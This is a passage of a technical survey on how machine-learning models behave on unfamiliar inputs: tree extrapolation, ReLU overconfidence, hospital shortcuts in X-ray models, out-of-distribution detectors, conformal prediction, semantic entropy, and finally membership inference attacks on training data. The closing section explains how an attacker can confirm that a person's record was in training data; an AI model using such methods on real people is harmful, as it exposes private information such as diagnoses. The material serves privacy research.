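A tree ensemble divides its inputs into boxes, each with a single output, and the outermost boxes extend without limit. Suppose a lender trains an ensemble to estimate house prices from floor area alone, using homes of 50 to 200 m² that sold for about £3,000 per square metre. Training only considers thresholds that separate some training examples from others, so no tree can test whether a home is larger than 200 m². If the highest threshold in any tree is 195 m², all homes above that size fall in the same leaf of each tree. The model therefore values a 250 m² home and a 1,000 m² home equally, at roughly £590,000, based on the training homes between 195 and 200 m². If the model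 had other inputs, such as postcode, those could still produce different estimates for the two homes.

A straight line fitted to the same sales would give £750,000 and £3 million. Those prices look more sensible, although the sales contain no evidence that mansions cost the same per square metre as flats. The bank's scorecard extrapolates in the same way. An applicant with an income of £1 million gets 500 points for it, so she would still get the loan if she had missed 32 payments in two years.

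Inspection can reveal this problem even when explaining a single decision of a large ensemble is intractable. A program can list every floor-area threshold in one pass through the trees, and the list would show that none is above 195 m². Readers would need another source to learn what larger homes are worth.

### Confidence that grows with distance

Many neural networks use a curve called ReLU, which outputs zero when a neuron's total is negative and the total itself when it is positive. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that such a classifier becomes almost certain of its answer if the input moves far enough out, in nearly every direction. The proof goes as follows:

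1. Each neuron is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a set of weighted sums, f(x) = Vx + a, in which each class k has its own row of weights v_k. The on-off patterns divide the inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a.
2. Start at the origin and move outwards through x, so that the input is αx for a growing number α. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The path therefore cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, it must at some point enter one and stay there.
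3. In that last region, the score for class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives class k

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k} exp[α(v_l − v_k)·x + a_l − a_k])

If class k has the largest v_k·x, then (v_l − v_k)·x is negative for every other class l. As α grows, the exponentials for those classes shrink toward zero and p_k approaches 1.

The theorem's only condition is that no two rows of V are identical in any region. A randomly chosen direction then has zero probability of producing a tie for the largest v_k·x. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless the network's output is constant. The condition would fail if, for example, every neuron in a layer switched off in some direction, because the scores would then stop changing.

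Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores in the last region is 0.5α − 1. The network is then 73% confident at α = 4, 98% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 20. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers the confidence at α = 20 to 98.9%, but it still approaches 100% as α increases.

Real inputs are often bounded. A pixel cannot be brighter than white, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit matters by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The factor was typically only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on house numbers or photographs. When they then clipped the scaled images to the permitted range of brightness, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least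 98.7% of them.

Ordinary unfamiliar images gave less extreme results. A network trained to sort photographs into ten classes had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of those classes. The digit network averaged only 46% on unscaled noise. The theorem concerns inputs very far from the training data, and confidence on closer inputs depends on what the network learned. It also does not apply to language models, because their attention layers do not divide the inputs into linear regions.

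A ReLU classifier behaves like this because of its architecture, so a researcher can predict the behavior without reading the weights. Reading them could show which class scores highest in a given direction, but that label would be meaningless.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

An input can be unfamiliar without being extreme. A chest X-ray from a new hospital looks much like any other, but a model may misread it if the model relied on something that the new hospital does differently. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not everywhere people want to use the model.

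In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

Even the first figure overstated how well the network detected pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. As a result, more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the test set came from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the other images came from NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. On images from a single hospital, where that rule could not help, the network scored 0.805 for one hospital and 0.733 for the other.

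Zech and colleagues tested whether the network's predictions depended on the hospital by building training sets of equal size that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored at the hospitals it was trained on and the lower it scored at others. This experiment is stronger evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have had other causes and is imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Models do not always perform worse at a new hospital, however. Networks trained on a single hospital's data did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital.

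Looking inside the model helped only in part. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps showed that it had learned to spot a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. When the researchers later looked at the images themselves, they found that this was because the emergency department's scans had inverted colours and distinctive text.

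DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Developers of early COVID-19 detectors had often taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections to predict the label perfectly. When DeGrave and colleagues trained models this way, the models lost half their predictive performance on outside data. They considered whether concept shift could explain the loss, since a positive label might mean visible disease in one collection and only a positive laboratory test in the other. But the loss remained when they counted a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and simpler models did no better.

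Saliency maps again highlighted markers on the image, this time the letters that show left and right. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This test used only one pair of images, but it shows that the marker can change the output.

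They conclude that developers should have to explain such models before hospitals use them, because testing at a second hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. In both of their datasets, for example, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from other patients. This is a good argument for inspection, but a map shows only which parts of an image a model used, and a person must work out what the model detected there. A shortcut spread over the whole image would be hard to see on a map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines the data instead, by checking whether a property such as sharpness or contrast is enough to separate positive from negative images. Either property was enough in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither was enough in any of three collections that medical professionals curated.

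*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that more data may not remove a shortcut. Another 10,000 images from the same two collections would contain the same clue.

### Equal scores, different models

In the pneumonia example, using the hospital as a shortcut raised the network's test score, so repeating the training would probably produce the same fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different cause. Training is underspecified when it could produce many models that score equally well on the usual test. Which one the developer gets is then a matter of chance, and the models may behave differently on other data.

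One of their examples is an epidemic model with two parameters, the rate β at which each infected person infects others and the number of days D for which people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, a model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits the early cases as well as one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

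This model is completely transparent, but reading its parameters alone does not show whether the forecast is right. An epidemiologist can learn from them what to check. If patients stay infectious for about ten days, she can reject the second model. D'Amour and colleagues note that researchers who advise governments use outside data in this way.

Nobody can do the same with a large network, because its weights don't represent anything as definite as days of infection. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that were identical except for the random numbers used in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the altered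 images. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and for 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings.

A larger model with more training data did much better on the pixelated images, at 55.5%, and its copies varied less, though on low-contrast images they still varied about 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. The researchers found similar differences between two copies of a network that detects eye disease. The copies differed only in their random numbers, and their calibration was nearly identical on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth.

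The earlier SHAP example, with one model that used x₁ and another that used x₂, was underspecified in the same way. Exact SHAP values could tell those two models apart, but to tell 50 image classifiers apart, a developer would have to guess that pixelation matters and test for it. The developer would learn nothing about blur or snow from that test.

### Boosted trees and networks under real shifts

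Gardner and colleagues compared 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks with real data. The models included three versions of gradient boosting, several networks designed for tables, and methods meant to withstand distribution shift. In each task they trained on some groups, such as certain schools or regions, and tested on others. These are the changes in accuracy for the best tuned boosted trees on some of the tasks:

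| Prediction | What differs between training and test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Will a pupil's next answer be correct? | School | −34.5 |
| Will a borrower repay a home-equity loan? | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| Does a person on a low income have public health insurance? | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Will a patient develop sepsis within six hours? | Length of stay | −6.1 |
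| Did a person vote for president? | Region | −2.6 |
| Does a worker earn at least $56,000? | Region | −1.3 |

No model consistently beat the baselines, which were boosted trees and a plain neural network. Some methods designed to handle shift reduced the drop in accuracy, but they were less accurate on familiar data. These results give a bank little basis for choosing between trees and networks to guard against shift.

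The sizes of the drops need careful interpretation. Gardner and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which good models get worse, so the table does not show how often that happens. Accuracy can also fall because the share of each outcome changes. If 90% of borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is right 90% of the time. In a group where 70% repay, the same model is right 70% of the time. This effect seems to be large in the benchmark, since accuracy on familiar data and the change in outcome shares together explain 99% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Most of the shifts are between groups of people, so they are a poor test of how trees handle values far beyond the training range.

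Across 15 tasks and many kinds of model, Gardner and colleagues found that models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on unfamiliar data, with a correlation of 0.81. D'Amour and colleagues found almost no such link among 50 image classifiers. The results probably differ because those classifiers had nearly the same score to begin with, while some of the models in Gardner's study were far more accurate than others. A test score can therefore help a developer reject a poor model, but it is much less useful for choosing between good ones.

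### Reasoning outside the training data

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) concludes that language models mostly cannot work out problems unlike those they have seen. The researchers trained models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, so they knew everything the models had seen, and then changed the task, length or format of the test problems. They found that written reasoning is "a brittle mirage" when a problem falls outside the training distribution. They attribute its success within that distribution to the models imitating reasoning that resembles their training examples.

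Controlling the training data is this work's main strength, but it is also the main reason to doubt that the results apply to commercial models. Training on one small, abstract world does little to push a model toward a general method. Commercial models train on a vast range of text, and many are also rewarded for solving difficult problems. The paper's theory allows for this difference because it makes success depend on how, and how much, a problem differs from the training data. With broader training data, fewer problems differ greatly from what the model has seen.

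ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, tests commercial models on problems meant to be new to them. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to its revised launch paper. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under its standard conditions for comparing models.

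Those conditions greatly affect scores. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% in another set-up, which uses features designed by OpenAI to also keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in that set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The same article gives a score of 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard set-up. Many reports wrongly compared that score with Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the test conditions were holding GPT-5.6 Sol back. Some of the early failures on these games were therefore failures of memory, and are weak evidence about whether a model could cope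 with novelty.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. In the second set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. It says Astra reduced each game to compact notes about objects, rules and planned moves, which looks more like working out a game than recalling one.

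These results make it hard to argue that language models fail on every unfamiliar task, but they cover only a narrow kind of novelty. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent how open-ended the real world is. It also does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### How new is a new game?

It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the games were to Astra by September. The scored games are separate from the public ones, but anyone can play the public ones and learn what sort of game to expect. Developers have a reason to train their models on similar games, because they publicise their results. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published scores on earlier ARC-AGI tests in 2025. A model trained on thousands of similar games could already be good at exploring a new one, as a person who has played many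 video games can be. Outsiders cannot check whether Astra was trained this way without knowing its training data.

The lender with the house-price model can easily see that 250 m² is outside a range of 50 to 200. Unusual combinations are harder to spot, since a home can have an ordinary size, age and postcode and still be unlike any home in the records. With a language model, an outsider usually has neither access to the training data nor an agreed way to measure how far an input is from it. Researchers who want to be certain that a problem is new can train their own model, as with DataAlchemy, but then they are studying a model that nobody uses. They can instead write new problems for a commercial model, but it may have been trained on something similar.

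Publishing the training data would help researchers judge whether an input is unfamiliar to a model, but it would not settle the question. If an examiner wrote a problem about 17 ferries that cross a strait at different speeds, a search of the training data for its wording would find nothing, but a search for its structure might find thousands of problems about trains. Researchers would still disagree about whether a model that solved the problem had met something unfamiliar.

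## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar input?

A bank could avoid some errors if its system recognised unusual applications and passed them to a person. An out-of-distribution detector is a program that scores each input and flags it as unfamiliar if the score passes a threshold. Developers cannot collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input, so they usually build detectors from the training data alone. Each design therefore relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones.

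### Confidence and distance

The simplest detector relies on the assumption that a classifier will be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the highest probability a network gave to any class as the detector's score. The AUC measures how well this score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

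| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten classes | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 93% | 0.61 |

The digit network was 91% confident about noise, but the detector still worked fairly well because the network was usually even more confident about real digits. The detector did much worse on blog posts, which are similar in style to newspaper text. The assumption that networks are less confident on unfamiliar inputs also fails for ReLU networks on extreme inputs, where confidence approaches 100%.

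Another common detector assumes that unfamiliar inputs cause unusual activity inside the network. It takes h, the activity in the last hidden layer, and measures how far it is from the average μ_c of each class c in the training data:

distance(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The matrix Σ describes how much activity normally varies in each direction. A departure of 3 counts as 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 3, but as 36 in one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

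Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures whether the input came from a different source, which is what the user wants to know. Low confidence means the model is unsure which of its classes fits, and a large distance means its activity is unusual. A network that learns to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes both from dogs. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 0.537, because the network's activity for dogs overlapped with its activity for cats.

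A model's confidence can be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. A photograph of several objects may be familiar but hard to label, and confidence-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also tested 14 image models using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

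To test whether a better score could solve the problem, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's activity for both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector would have no foreign images to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. For the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. A non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible.

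Developers can also show the model some foreign examples during training. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" class, filled with cups and skyscrapers, to a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines. The network then identified bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice. Another method trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of foreign images. This improved detection in most of their tests but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. The method would suit a hospital poorly, because a hospital would rather have a model that reads images from a new scanner correctly than one that flags them all.

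### Foreign images that score as more likely

A detector based on a generative model can miss unfamiliar inputs, even though such a model seems better suited to the task because it learns the distribution of the inputs. The detector flags inputs to which the model assigns a low likelihood p(x). In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow on photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They expected the house numbers to have lower likelihoods than the training images, but the model assigned them higher ones.

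Likelihood is measured here in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs from the training collection needed 3.46 bits on average, and house numbers needed 2.39. With 3,072 colour values per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, and each bit fewer doubles the likelihood. Two other kinds of generative model also rated the house numbers as more likely than the photographs, and averaging five copies of Glow did not fix the problem. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not rate the photographs as more likely.

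The likelihood can be highest at a point where real examples almost never occur. Suppose each of the 3,072 values independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model has learned this distribution perfectly. For images whose values also average 0 but have variance s², the average log-likelihood is

constant − ½ × 3,072 × s²

The last term is −1,536 for the training images and about −1,229 for foreign images with a variance of 0.8, so the foreign images score higher. An image with every value at 0 would score highest, although the distribution would practically never produce one.

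House numbers have roughly the same average colour values as the photographs but vary less. Using an approximation that assumes equal averages, Nalisnick and colleagues show that a simplified version of Glow should give house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, whatever its parameters. The researchers could also raise an image's likelihood by making it greyer.

A perfect model of familiar data isn't necessarily the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. The correct model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although unfamiliar inputs are rarely near −2. Its AUC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left scores 0.92 because it treats larger numbers as more suspicious. Choosing the better detector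 requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

### What training data cannot settle

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that learning to detect unfamiliar data from familiar data alone is impossible in general. Detection counts as learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow, whatever unfamiliar inputs it later meets from a given range of possibilities. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If some students' applications look exactly like those of settled families, the best decision about them depends on how common each group is, which an algorithm can't learn from training data that contain no students.

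Detection can be impossible even without overlap. Suppose a lender's records contain homes of 120 and 121 m² but none in between. The records don't show whether a home of 120.5 m² is an ordinary one that hasn't been sold yet or one from a foreign group. If the lender knew that foreign homes always differed from ordinary ones by more than 2 m², it could safely accept any home within 2 m² of one in its records.

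*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that such a gap makes detection learnable, although the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. If the familiar data also stay within a known range, the same number of examples is enough for every distribution. Without a gap or some similar assumption, knowing only that familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap is not enough to make detection learnable.

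The number of examples needed can still be enormous. For one variable, five well-placed examples can cover a range ten times as wide as the gap, but covering a box of that width in 20 variables takes more than 10²¹ examples. Real data usually occupy a small part of such a box, so fewer are needed. The gap is also an assumption about inputs that the lender has not seen, which is the harder problem.

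Detectors can still work in some situations despite these theorems. In an extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) find that detection is learnable for images when the foreign ones clearly differ in content and style from the familiar ones. They conclude that developers should design detectors for particular situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

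### Five false alarms for every real one

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it catches 95 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

If half the inputs were unfamiliar, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its AUC would not change, because the AUC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn about this and also report a measure that does depend on how common they are. But two-thirds of the images in their test with scenes were unfamiliar, a far larger share than most banks or hospitals would expect.

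The image detectors that Li and colleagues tested would do worse than the one in this example. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, they caught fewer than 40% of foreign images on average. If foreign images made up 1% of the total, fewer than 8% of the detectors' flags would be correct.

### Testing a whole batch

A change that is impossible to see in one application may be obvious in a thousand. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to test whether a batch of new inputs follows the same distribution as earlier data. The best overall was to run both batches through the existing classifier and compare the probabilities it gave to each class. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

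Z = max over z of |share of old scores ≤ z − share of new scores ≤ z|

Suppose 30% of last year's applicants scored 40 or less, compared with 42% this month, and the gap is smaller at every other score. Then Z = 0.12. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.19 about 5% of the time, so the bank cannot conclude that anything has changed. With 1,000 in each group, that threshold falls to 0.06, so a gap of 0.12 is clear evidence of a change.

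In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments on images, the best method detected large shifts 54% of the time from 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect small shifts as often. Shifts that affected only 10% of the images were also hard to detect, so a batch test is a poor way to find a few strange inputs among many ordinary ones.

A detected shift need not reduce accuracy. With 100,000 applicants in each group, a gap of less than one percentage point would be statistically significant, but it might not affect the bank's decisions. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the earlier images showed objects from one side and the new images from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. They even found a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which was also harmless and came from slight differences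 in how the sixes were drawn.

A test of the inputs can also miss a harmful shift, such as a recession that makes borrowers less likely to repay but doesn't change their loan applications. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. People then label the inputs it is most confident are new, and the developer compares the original model's answers with those labels. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole batch, but a bank still has to wait to learn whether borrowers repay.

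### A guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction does not try to identify unfamiliar inputs. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual version, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets it out, works as follows:

1. Set aside n past cases that the model did not use in training.
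2. Measure how wrong the model was on each one.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the n errors, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, output every answer that would give an error of q or less.

Suppose a lender sets aside 99 house sales and wants an error rate of 10%. It takes the 90th smallest error in its model's price estimates for those sales, say £40,000, and reports each new estimate as a range of £40,000 either way. A classifier might output "pneumonia or bronchitis" instead of one diagnosis.

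The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. As *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains, the new home's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce wide ranges.

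The 90% is an average over all homes. If one home in ten is unusual, the ranges could be right for 95% of ordinary homes but only 45% of unusual ones. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, a method can guarantee the rate for each kind of input only by outputting every possible answer.

The guarantee also fails if new cases come from a different distribution. The tree ensemble that valued every large home at about £590,000 would give a 1,000 m² mansion a range of £550,000 to £630,000, even if it was worth £3 million. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns that "distribution-free", the usual description of the method, does not mean that it is robust to such a shift.

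Some versions tolerate gradual change better. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give some past cases more weight than others, for example recent ones, and lose substantially less coverage when the data drift. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a limit on the loss for its own version, if the cases are independent:

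coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − (2/n) × Σ d(P_i, P_new)

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that an old distribution P_i and the new one assign to the same event. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is 90% without drift but only 70% if d averages 0.1. Actual coverage may be higher. The lender can't use this formula to find out how far the market has moved, because it would need to know that already to calculate the guarantee.

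### Asking a language model the same question repeatedly

A language model's uncertainty is harder to measure because it can express one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure it across meanings rather than words. A program asks the model the same question several times and uses another language model to group answers that mean the same thing. It then calculates

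semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to one group, so if those are the only answers the entropy is zero. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each date was a separate group, and the entropy was ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect answers. It misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the semantic entropy is zero. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same weakness in SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares repeated answers. Correct answers can also have high entropy. A model asked several times to name a French city might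 say Paris, Lyon and Nice.

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested semantic entropy on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five sets of questions. The method's AUC averaged 0.75 for Llama and 0.66 for Mistral, and ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 across the ten tests. Both models are small, so these figures may not apply to the largest ones.

Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) achieves the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether semantic entropy would be high, which avoids repeated sampling when the probe is used. But a probe trained this way will probably miss the same consistent errors that semantic entropy misses.

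A probe could learn to catch consistent errors if it were trained on correct and incorrect answers, but people would have to label those answers first. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, trains what it calls a semantic entropy probe on such labels. The benchmark's results therefore may not apply to the original probe, which learned from entropy.

Recent comparisons also differ in the computation and training data they give each method. *ICR Probe* (2025) compares its own probe with semantic entropy but calls the comparison uneven, because the probe needs only one pass through the model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tests probes alongside methods based on repeated answers and on attention. It finds that a linear probe can detect hallucinations from activity in the middle layers. The probes were trained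 on 70% of the labelled examples and tested on another 20% from the same collection, an advantage that methods without training do not have. A bank that wanted to rely on a probe for unfamiliar questions would have to test it on questions from a different source.

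## How can private training data be recovered from a model?

A model often behaves differently on examples it was trained on than on new ones, and an attacker can use that difference to learn about the people in the training data. The difference arises because the model memorises particular training examples, storing them in its parameters. Memorisation can let an attacker confirm that someone's record was in the data, rebuild a table of records, or make a language model reproduce training text word for word.

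### How models come to memorise

Training can reduce a model's error on an example either by finding a general pattern or by fitting the parameters to that one example. Suppose a bank's past borrowers include a 93-year-old beekeeper who earned £200,000 and defaulted. If nothing in the other records predicts her default, a model can get her case right only by storing something about it. A large network has enough parameters to do this, but the scorecard has too few point values to single out one borrower among thousands.

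Rare records are especially exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments by Feldman and Zhang in which adding an unusual example to the training data changed the model far more than adding a typical one. It also cites evidence that some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy on new data, so developers may not be able to remove it all without making the model less accurate.

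Repetition has a similar effect, because the parameters move a little further towards fitting an example each time it comes up in training. A passage quoted on thousands of sites gets thousands of these adjustments, while a paragraph on one obscure web page may get only one. Even so, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) write in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that nobody fully understands why models memorise some training data and not the rest.

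Researchers infer memorisation from a model's outputs because nobody can find memorised text by reading its parameters. A network has no list of training records, and each weight helps to produce many different outputs. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage that wasn't in the prompt, the parameters must contain it in some form because, as Cooper and Grimmelmann put it in an earlier paper, "There is nowhere else it could be." A failed extraction doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model may have memorised text that nobody has found a way to extract.

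### How much a model can store

A correct output is not always a sign of memorisation. A model that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. The information that the model has memorised about a text x is

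memorised bits = log₂ max(p(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x)

where p(x) and p_ref(x) are the probabilities that the model and the reference model assign to the text. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the model gives it 2⁻¹⁰, the model has memorised 90 bits about it.

Morris and colleagues measured how much small language models can memorize by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They increased the amount of data until the models stored no more. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

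Other papers report different limits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. Capacity seems to depend on the model and on what it has to store, rather than being fixed at 3.6 bits per parameter.

Even at the highest of these figures, a language model cannot contain all its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about a two-thousandth of that text. This is still enough space for 18,000 novels, if each compresses to 200 kilobytes, so a model can contain whole books even if it stores almost none of its training data.

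### Was this person's record in the data?

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a person's record works out whether it was in the training data. This can reveal something that isn't in the record. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, confirming that a man's record was in the data would reveal his diagnosis.

The simplest membership inference attack classifies a record as training data if the model's error on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, using equal numbers of images from inside and outside the training data. The attack was right about 60% of the time. It should have been most reliable on the 1% of images with the lowest error, but only 48% of those were in the training data, because some images are easy for any model, even one that wasn't trained on them.

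Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio test allows for this by asking how surprising the model's confidence is for that particular record. They train many comparison models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without. For each model they take its confidence p in the correct answer and convert it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve. They fit one curve to the models trained with the record and another to the rest. Then they look up the φ of the model under attack on both curves:

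Λ = (height of the "with" curve at φ) / (height of the "without" curve at φ)

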